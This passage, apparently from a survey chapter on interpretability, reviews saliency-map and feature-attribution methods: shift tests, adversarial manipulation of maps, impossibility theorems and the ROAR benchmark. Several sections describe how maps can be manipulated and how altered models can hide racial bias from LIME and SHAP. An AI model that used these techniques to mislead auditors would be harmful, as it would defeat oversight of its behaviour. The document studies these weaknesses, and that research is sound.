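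Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1 and constructed a second one for values from −1 to 0, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, giving identical maps for the two networks, while input times gradient failed, giving different ones. SmoothGrad's result matched that of the method it averaged. Passing is only weak evidence in favor of Guided Backpropagation, since its maps had also hardly changed when the weights were randomized.

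The gradient passes only because the change is a shift. Suppose a data file gives a length in centimetres instead of metres, so that $x'=100x$ and the equivalent model is $f'(x')=0.02x'$. The gradient drops from 2 to 0.02, while input times gradient stays at 2. In a model with several inputs, the gradient's ranking of them would depend on the units. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the gradient passes only when the two networks have identical weights.

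### Whether moving the baseline answers the objection

Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a shift cancels if the baseline shifts too. In the example, a baseline of 0 becomes −1, and the score is $(0-(-1))\times2=2$, as before. With $x_0$ for the baseline, the general case takes one line:

$$\big((x+m)-(x_0+m)\big)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f'\big(x_0+m+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)\,d\alpha=(x-x_0)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

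If the baseline stays at 0, the score is $(0-0)\times2=0$ and the method fails. Kindermans and colleagues found that the maps were identical when they set the baseline to the lowest pixel value in the data, which moves with the shift, but differed when they set it to zero. MNIST digits are white on black, so zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps can be expected to differ because one compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one.

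They then broke the black baseline as well, by adding a pattern instead of a single number. In one experiment they drew a cat by hand, called the drawing $\hat s$, and solved for the shift that would make input times gradient reproduce it for a chosen digit:

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\nabla f(x)}-x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad(x+m)\odot\nabla f(x)=\hat s$$

Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Input times gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either of two uniform baseline images all produced a visible cat as the explanation for a digit. They say that every Integrated Gradients baseline failed, but this holds only for the two they tried. A baseline with the same pattern added would have cancelled the cat exactly.

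Moving the baseline therefore restores the original map, but this requires knowing how the data were shifted. A user who receives a trained network and a description of its input format can't tell which input represents the absence of information. Even without a shift, nothing in the method makes black the right choice, and Kindermans and colleagues show that maps of the same photograph differ visibly between baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested black for images, while other studies have used an average image. The objection now concerns the choice of baseline, which is easier to manage. People accept an inflation figure that depends on a base year as long as the year is stated, and a map from Integrated Gradients likewise needs a stated baseline.

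*PatternAttribution* was the only method tested that multiplies by something input-like and still withstood every shift. It estimates its reference point from how pixel values vary together in the data, which a constant shift doesn't affect. Most of the paper's authors had also invented that method. The paper says that normalizing the data first would protect many other methods against this particular change, but that this is not a systematic solution.

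*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) also warns that explanations under two metrics, or rules for measuring distance between data points, may not be interchangeable even when accuracy is similar. It therefore recommends reporting the metric. The classifiers it compares can disagree on individual cases, so this is a looser test than one that keeps the function identical.

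### Changes too small to notice

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and searched for a small change $\delta$ to the image that would alter the map $I$ as much as possible:

$$\max_\delta\;D\big(I(x),I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every }i\ \text{and the same predicted label}$$

Here $D$ measures how different two maps are. In their main examples $\varepsilon$ was 8, so no colour value changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the layers. The images were 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

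As a control, they randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 8. For all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The searches changed the maps far more, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one photograph of a truck, a search moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck, and the network still predicted "trailer truck".

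The control result is less severe than it sounds, because an ImageNet image has about 50,000 pixels and two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also report in an appendix that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Pixel rankings can easily change while the highlights stay on the same object. After random noise, a reader could still trust the general region a map highlights, but not its list of the most important pixels.

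Ghorbani and colleagues found the same weakness in *influence functions*, which explain a prediction by estimating how the network's error on a test image would change if a given training image counted for more. They retrained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. At $\varepsilon=8$, their attack left on average only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became even more confident that the test image was a sunflower. Random changes had much less effect. At a strength of about 10, the old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.8.

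### Kinks and curvature

A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. Within a piece the gradient is constant, and at the border between two pieces it jumps, while the output changes smoothly enough that nobody would notice, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. Take the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

At $(1.00,\,0.99)$ the output is 1.00 and the gradient is $(1,0)$. At $(0.99,\,1.00)$ the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is $(0,1)$. Changing each input by 0.01 has moved all the importance from the first to the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ has the same problem, because it also gives all the credit to the larger input.

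Ghorbani and colleagues argued that large images make the problem worse. For a single unit with output $g(w^Tx)$, where $g$ is a smooth function, a small change $\delta$ alters each pixel's gradient by the proportion

$$\frac{w^T\delta\;g''(w^Tx)}{g'(w^Tx)}$$

An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ maximizes $w^T\delta$ by moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, this equals $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, or about $388\,\varepsilon$ for the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image and $55\,\varepsilon$ for the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically give only about $\varepsilon$. The experiments are consistent with this calculation, since the CIFAR-10 maps were more robust and random changes affected the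 maps much less than the searches did.

The single unit is a poor model of a changing map, though, because its gradient changes by the same proportion at every pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale their maps before comparing them, which would remove this change. For the rescaled map to change, the network needs at least two parts that respond to different inputs, so that a small change can alter which part dominates, as in the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$.

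Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave a more general explanation based on curvature. They also strengthened the attack by choosing in advance how the altered map would look. They changed a photograph of a dog until its map matched a cat's, and made another map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation. No classification changed, and the full list of class probabilities typically moved by only about a thousandth. The methods they manipulated included PatternAttribution, which had withstood every shift.

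To see where curvature comes in, imagine all the images that get the same score as forming a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply. For two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem covers networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

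$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper and the function closer to a ReLU. The bound also grows with $\beta$, so it guarantees nothing for an actual ReLU network. Two images with nearly the same pixel values can also be far apart along a folded surface, which allows their maps to be very different.

### Smoothing the map

The bound suggests a remedy that Dombrowski and colleagues call $\beta$-smoothing. The original network still makes the predictions, but the map is computed on a copy that uses softplus in place of the ReLUs, with $\beta$ around 1. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with $\beta=1$, the gradient is then about $(0.5025,\,0.4975)$ at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and the reverse at $(0.99,\,1.00)$, so it no longer jumps between the two inputs.

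When they lowered $\beta$ or added more noise in SmoothGrad, manipulated images produced their original maps again. They also proved that for a one-layer network, averaging the gradient over a suitable distribution of noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. Lowering $\beta$ takes less computation, with one pass through the network instead of SmoothGrad's 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but both kinds of smoothed map were much harder to manipulate than the originals.

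The drawback is that the map now describes a different network. The smoothed version of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ outputs about 1.69 at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ instead of 1.00. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) put softplus into a trained 50-layer image classifier and got the most stable maps of any remedy they tried. However, the classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level for its ten classes. $\beta$-smoothing wouldn't reduce the accuracy of the predictions, because the original network still makes them. But the map might come from a copy that can't do the task, and it is unclear why such a map should be faithful to the original. The accuracy loss depends on the network. A vision transformer in the same study fell only from 67% to 59%.

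### Altered models

Other researchers altered the model instead of the image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that altering a network can radically change its saliency maps while barely affecting its accuracy. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that both methods can produce innocuous explanations for a model that discriminates by race.

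In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) answer that a model can hide its bias from LIME and SHAP in this way only if the user can't inspect how it is built. That is a fair answer for a developer debugging a model, but it is much less reassuring for a regulator who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the outputs.

### Fragile maps or fragile models

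Despite their title, Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the saliency methods were broken. The gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so it is correct for both the original image and the altered one. Both maps are also correct for $\max(x_1,x_2)$, because at the first point a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a tiny increase in $x_2$ does not, while at the second point the reverse is true. On this view the network is fragile, and an accurate map has to change when the network's sensitivity does.

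This defence does not work against the shift experiments. The original and corrected networks compute the same function of the picture, so any difference between their maps must come from the encoding or the baseline.

Early readers sometimes took a change in the saliency map as a change in the basis for the network's prediction. In *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, Chang and Lipson (2019) listed the robustness of saliency maps as their seventh myth, based on Ghorbani and colleagues' paper. They wrote that an altered image of a monarch butterfly was classified by the green leaves behind the butterfly instead of its wings. But the attack shows only that the map's highlighted area moved to the leaves, and it is disputed whether the basis for the prediction changed too.

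Ju and colleagues designed an experiment to answer this question for text. They built a model whose first part selects a share of the words and whose second part predicts from those words alone, so the selected words show what evidence the model used without any saliency method. For film reviews, the first part kept 20% of the words. Ju and colleagues then replaced up to a tenth of each review's words with synonyms, looking for versions that changed the selection but not the prediction. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version whose selection did not overlap with the original. The figure rose to 50.5% when they could replace up to a fifth of the words.

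So a model can reach the same answer from different evidence after a trivial edit, and a faithful map should then change. Ju and colleagues point out that with two possible labels, even random reasoning would give the same prediction half the time. But their model has an unusual, separate selection step, and an ordinary network may switch evidence less abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues also set a stricter condition by holding all the class probabilities nearly constant, but a network can arrive at the same probabilities in more than one way.

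More evidence comes from changing how the network learns. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have gradients like those of a network that resists attacks on its predictions. The new networks also resisted such attacks better. Since the target gradients came from a robust network, the new networks may have acquired some of its robustness by copying them. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the targets with SmoothGrad improved the results further, which copying alone would not explain.

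Mehrpanah and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They kept the gradient method the same and compared ways to train the 50-layer classifier. Their sensitivity measure, roughly the largest difference between the original map and one that an attacker can reach, runs from 0 for an unchanged map to about 2 for a reversed one:

| Remedy | Accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 |
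| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 |
| Search for flat minima | 79% | 0.30 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The learning rate sets how much each training step adjusts the weights. Raising it cut the sensitivity to a sixth and improved accuracy with no extra computation, while the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. Since changing the learning rate helped, much of the fragility must come from the network and not from the gradient method alone. The figures vary a lot (the 0.61 has a spread of 0.5), and the networks were trained from scratch on a small dataset. The gains often failed to carry over to attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer weights each part of its input.

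*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) retrains the model with an objective that rewards a match between the map of a transformed image and the transformed map of the original. The paper changes the model because a more stable explanation method would still leave the model dependent on unstable evidence.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer, which provably stays the same for any input within a certain distance of the original. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this technique to each pixel of a map, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a similar approach for circuits. The guarantee applies to the smoothed result, so it is weak evidence about whether the original map was faithful.

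Some proposals require stability for its own sake, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes it the first axiom. Stability is not enough, because a program that printed the same picture for every image would be perfectly stable. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) makes the requirement depend on the map's purpose. A developer tracing an error wants to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones such as background noise. Someone using the model to learn about the world, such as what predicts a disease, needs the influences that hold across similar cases and might reasonably want a map that is more stable than the model.

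### Worst cases and ordinary use

A worst-case search can find a misleading image close to the original, but it does not measure how often a user would come across one. In the single-unit calculation, the best attack on an ImageNet image was nearly 400 times as strong as a typical random change of the same size. Worst cases matter when someone who wants to mislead users can alter the image or the model. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Without an attacker, the relevant evidence is how maps respond to ordinary variation.

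Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked at both. For the worst case, they searched a small neighbourhood $B$ of each input $x$ for the point where the explanation $e$ changed most for its distance:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\in B}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

A change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a remarkably different gradient map. Random noise, used to represent ordinary variation, barely changed the predicted probabilities for MNIST digits, but the maps varied considerably, most of all those from LIME and occlusion. The MNIST result is better evidence of instability in everyday use than the mastiff result, although it consists of a few example maps.

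Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also compared explanations for real inputs. They searched about 600 records from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with predictions of whether they would reoffend, and found two similar defendants with very different explanations. No attacker had altered the records, but they had picked the most extreme pair in the set. It would be more useful to know what share of similar defendants have clearly different explanations.

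Later studies often measure stability by sampling. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients, takes the largest change in the map over ten small random perturbations, and states that this is not an exact worst-case bound. Ten random draws in a space of 150,000 dimensions will almost certainly miss the direction an attacker would choose. A good score is therefore evidence that the map will withstand sensor noise or image compression, but not that it will withstand deliberate manipulation.

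The plain version of the shift test reproduces something that happens in ordinary practice. Software routinely recentres data before training, and anyone who then uses input times gradient gets a map that depends on where the software put zero. Making a hand-drawn cat appear in the map does require an attacker, and a person looking at the map of a digit would notice the cat. Kindermans and colleagues were more concerned about sound and text, where a false pattern in the scores might not look wrong to anyone.

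## Mathematical results on what attribution can and cannot show

Experiments can show that a saliency map misleads for particular networks and images, but not whether a better method would avoid the problem. A proof can answer that question for every network that meets its assumptions. Some proofs about saliency maps identify a defect in one way of passing signals back through a network. Others establish limits on Integrated Gradients, SHAP and every other method that shares two of their properties.

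### Methods that discard negative signals

Guided Backpropagation blocks negative signals during the backward pass, and its maps barely changed in the weight test. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what this blocking does in an untrained network. Their network has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that produces the class scores. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

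Take one image patch $y$, one filter $w$, and the weight $V$ that connects the filter's response to the class score. The filter adds $Vw$ to this patch of the map, but only if it responded to the patch ($w^Ty>0$) and $V$ is positive. Averaged over many filters, the contribution is

$$\mathbb E[\max(V,0)]\;\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^Ty>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

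The filters that respond to a patch all point partly in its direction, and their other components cancel out, leaving a copy of the patch rescaled to a standard length. The overlapping copies approximately rebuild the image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The plain gradient also keeps negative values of $V$, and because $V$ averages zero, the copies cancel and leave only noise.

The copy is good only if there are many filters relative to the patch size. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, around 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit takes the whole image as its patch, and even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

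The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so Nie and colleagues extended it by approximation to VGG-16, a trained image classifier. Its convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and backpropagating from any unit in the next layer then produces nearly the same picture. The Guided Backpropagation map should therefore be a partial copy of the image that hardly depends on the class. They inspected the weights of only two of these units, but their experiments are consistent with this prediction. When they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby" (a fur hat), the gradient map changed drastically, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

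This account also fits Yona and Greenfeld's espresso and baboon experiment, in which Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph only after training. Training determines which patches get through the convolutional layers, so the map can depend on what the network learned without depending on which class the user asks about. Nie and colleagues go too far when they call the maps unrelated to the network's decisions.

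Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a related result for methods that pass back only positive contributions, including one common version of LRP. At each layer, these methods multiply the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and that the signal starts as $(1,0)$ to explain "cat" and as $(0,1)$ to explain "dog":

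| Layers passed | "Cat" signal | "Dog" signal | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so only the direction affects how the map looks. After three layers, the two maps would look the same.

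The theorem covers any convergent sequence of non-negative matrices, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. The product of the matrices then sends every starting signal in the same direction. Real networks have finitely many layers, and convolutional layers mix distant parts of the image slowly, so convergence is only approximate. In VGG-16, convergence was still close enough to make the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" almost identical. The last layers, which decide between the two labels, have the least influence on the map.

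Matrices with negative entries can avoid this convergence, but they don't always. The matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ keeps the two signals at right angles however many times it is applied. With rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, the cosines after one, two and three applications are −0.8, −0.976 and −0.997, so one map approaches the negative of the other. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence even in versions of LRP that pass back some negative signals. They also measured it in Guided Backpropagation and in PatternAttribution, which had withstood every shift of the input, although the theorem covers neither method.

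Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP don't have this problem. Neither does DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. Some researchers tried to repair LRP by passing back negative signals in the final layers only. In VGG-16, the choice of class then affected the brightness of each region of the map, but not the detail within it.

While repeating the weight test, Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The published results therefore overstate how little these maps change under complete randomization, and the bug may have affected the matching X-ray maps too. Sixt and colleagues still reproduced the main finding for the later layers. For a completely random network, the analysis by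 Nie and colleagues predicts a similar but not identical map, because the network has no trained filters to remove patches.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that these theories describe known behaviour and predict nothing new. It proposes reading the maps as the input information that the network uses, rather than as importance scores. The objection is a little unfair, since the convergence theorem predicted that DeepLIFT would fail if its positive and negative contributions could no longer mix, and it did. This reading of the maps may suit someone looking for a feature that the network should ignore, but it doesn't help explain why the answer was "cat" and not "dog".

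### The same probabilities from different scores

Classifiers usually turn their class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities alone but alters the gradients:

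$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

$$\nabla\big(S_c(x)+g(x)\big)=\nabla S_c(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

For example, let the scores of two classes be $S_1=2x_1$ and $S_2=0$. Adding $g=5x_2-2x_1$ to both gives $5x_2$ and $5x_2-2x_1$. The difference is still $2x_1$, so the probabilities don't change and still depend only on $x_1$. But the gradient of the first score changes from $(2,0)$ to $(0,5)$, which assigns all the importance to $x_2$, an input that doesn't affect the probabilities.

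The only assumption is that the network can represent $g$. Standard training does not rule this out, because its objective depends only on the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering the VGG19 classifier. On a photograph of a soccer ball, the Grad-CAM map computed from the scores moved to the upper left corner, while the map computed from the probabilities did not move.

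Explaining the logarithm of the probability instead removes the problem, because its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla S_c-\sum_k p_k\nabla S_k$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so any added $\nabla g$ cancels. The problem is therefore the choice of output to explain. When the network is very confident, though, the gradient used in the remedy is close to zero, and noise can easily dominate it.

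Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny ripple can change the gradient of the log-probability. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its gradient by up to 10. This is another case of the curvature problem, and unlike the softmax result, it changes the output slightly.

Gradients often highlight the object, which is puzzling if they could be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that $e^{S_c(x)}$ acts as a rough model of how common an image is within class $c$, so the gradient shows what would make the image more typical of the class. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network to match the distribution of real images more closely. Its gradients were better than an ordinary network's at finding pixels that a classifier could do without, even when the classifier was that ordinary network. However, a simple penalty on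 large gradients also worked, so smoothness may explain part of the improvement.

### Complete and linear methods

The broadest of these results is in Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, whose authors include Been Kim of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It concerns methods with two properties. One is completeness, extended from a single baseline input to a distribution $\mu$ of them, with $\phi_j$ for the attribution of feature $j$:

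$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

$\mu$ is usually the training data for SHAP and a single image for Integrated Gradients. The other property, *linearity*, means that when the model is a sum of separate functions $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Together, the two properties leave no freedom for such a model. Feature $j$ must get $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E f_j(X_j)$, which depends on what the function does at the baseline, perhaps far from the input in question. Suppose there is one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Compare

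$$a(x)=x,\qquad b(x)=\begin{cases}3x & x\le\tfrac12\\ 2-x & x>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But a small increase in $x$ raises $a$ and lowers $b$. If the output were the chance of getting a loan and $x$ a feature the applicant could change, advice to increase $x$ slightly because of its positive attribution would be good under $a$ and bad under $b$. Functions that behave the same near the input can also get different attributions. A third function could equal $x$ near 1 and be −4 at the baseline, and its attribution would be 5 even though it matches $a$ near the input.

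The general proof follows the same plan: fix any behaviour near the input, then bend the function elsewhere until the attribution has whatever value one likes. Bilodeau and colleagues put the conclusion in terms of a user who must choose between two hypotheses about the model after seeing the attribution. *Specificity* is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method,

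$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1$$

A coin toss gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, so the attribution cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem covers questions about how the output changes when one feature changes within some range. These include whether the output is sensitive to the feature, whether a person should raise or lower the feature to get a better result (*recourse*), and whether the model relies on a *spurious feature*, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

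The result requires a baseline that includes values outside the range in question, as a black image normally does. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

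This result rules out only a worst-case guarantee, and training might rarely produce the functions that violate it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attributions answered questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image test used single pixels, and people usually read a heatmap by region.

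They advise stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. One can test whether an output responds to a feature by trying many values of the feature and checking whether the output changes. This requires a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, the output can change no faster than the features, and the user wants to detect an output change of 1% when features vary by 5%. By their formula, five runs detect such a change over 90% of the time for one feature, with no false alarms. A ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

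### What the user already knows about the model

The plain gradient is not complete and does not depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can be used to answer the sensitivity question when the change is small enough. How small the change must be depends on the model, although their proposition reads as if one size would work for a whole class of models. At $x=0$, the functions $0$ and $1000x^2$ both have a gradient of zero, but a step of 0.1 leaves the first at 0 and raises the second to 10.

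Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a general theory of this dependence for tabular data. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone allows. For the class of all differentiable functions, the gradient is uninformative because a function can have any gradient at one point and still change rapidly nearby. The gradient becomes informative if the user knows that it is bounded and cannot change quickly. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when their depth is limited.

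This narrows the pessimistic conclusion, since whether a given map is useful depends on what else the user knows. Günther and colleagues recommend supplying that knowledge with the explanation, for example as a bound on the model's complexity. Collecting more explanations doesn't replace it, because any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations remains uninformative for the unrestricted classes.

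But by the paper's strict standard, an explanation counts only if it rules something out with certainty. A user who thinks erratic functions are unlikely but possible might still learn something from a gradient. The paper leaves that case to future work, although it is more realistic for trained networks, which are neither arbitrary functions nor functions with a known limit on their curvature.

Low curvature also makes the choice of method matter less. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete for a fixed baseline $x'$ and linear in a broader sense, so that the attribution for a sum of any two models is the sum of their attributions. They add two conditions. A feature that never affects the output must get zero, and models with nearly equal outputs must get nearly equal attributions. On a smooth model, every such method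 gives approximately

$$\nabla f(x)\odot(x-x')$$

with an error that shrinks to zero as the model becomes linear. This is input times gradient measured from the baseline, so its habit of copying edges from the image may carry over to the others.

Integrated Gradients violates the last condition. The function $0.001\sin(10{,}000(x_1-x_2))$ never exceeds 0.001, but with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$ the method gives scores of 10 and −10. The conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients, because the gradient of a model with low curvature hardly changes along the path. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. Dropping the others is a reasonable response to the theorem, but it gives up the guarantee that the scores account for the whole change in the output.

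### Questions about the data

Attributions can also mislead people who use them to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that gradients, LRP, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor records the quantity of interest plus background noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so an attribution that marks the second sensor is faithful to the model. But the second reading alone predicts nothing about the quantity of interest, so it is a mistake to read the map as a list of things related to that quantity.

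Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof of another such limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature in order, not that scores add up to the output. Suppose a lender's model can rely on either income or the ratio of debt to income. Two equally good training runs may favour different features, so a complete ranking that is faithful to both models would have to change between runs and would not be stable.

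Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models made the rankings stable, but required treating some features as tied. These results are not evidence against a map of one particular network.

### Faults of a rule and limits of any map

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures to a choice that the user never stated, such as the baseline or the rule for passing signals back. Some of these choices are bad for the user's purpose. For example, a rule that makes the maps for two classes converge is bad for comparing those classes, and it is easy to replace the rule or explain a probability instead.

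The limits for complete and linear methods are harder to avoid, but they don't apply to every possible attribution. For example, a map that records how much the output changes when each feature rises by one unit gives that change exactly, for any model. Such a map is generally not complete, so the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover it. However, it is uninformative in the sense that Günther and colleagues use if the model can be any continuous function, because it fixes the output at only a few points. A map can show the effect it measures, but drawing further conclusions requires knowledge of the model that the map doesn't contain.

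The same limit applies to attributions computed inside the network. The layers above a group of units are a function of those units' activations, so the same theorems apply to complete and linear attributions at that level whenever the assumptions hold. A circuit explanation is a different kind of claim, about which computation takes place, and whether the data identify only one circuit is a separate question.

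## Benchmarks with a known answer: explainable AI's first response

The theorems limit what a map can guarantee, but they don't establish which method a developer should use on a particular network. From 2018 onwards, researchers in explainable AI tried to compare methods with benchmarks, which replace visual judgement with a score. Some benchmarks delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the network performs. Others train a network on data that force it to rely on a feature the researchers chose, or compare the map with a doctor's outline of the disease. Every design depends on an assumption about what a good map would show, and the rankings of methods depended heavily on that assumption.

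### Removing pixels and training again

To deal with the risk that a network breaks down only because images with deleted pixels look unfamiliar, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
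2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five new networks each time.

The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the map, because the removed pixels must have held information that the remaining ones lack.

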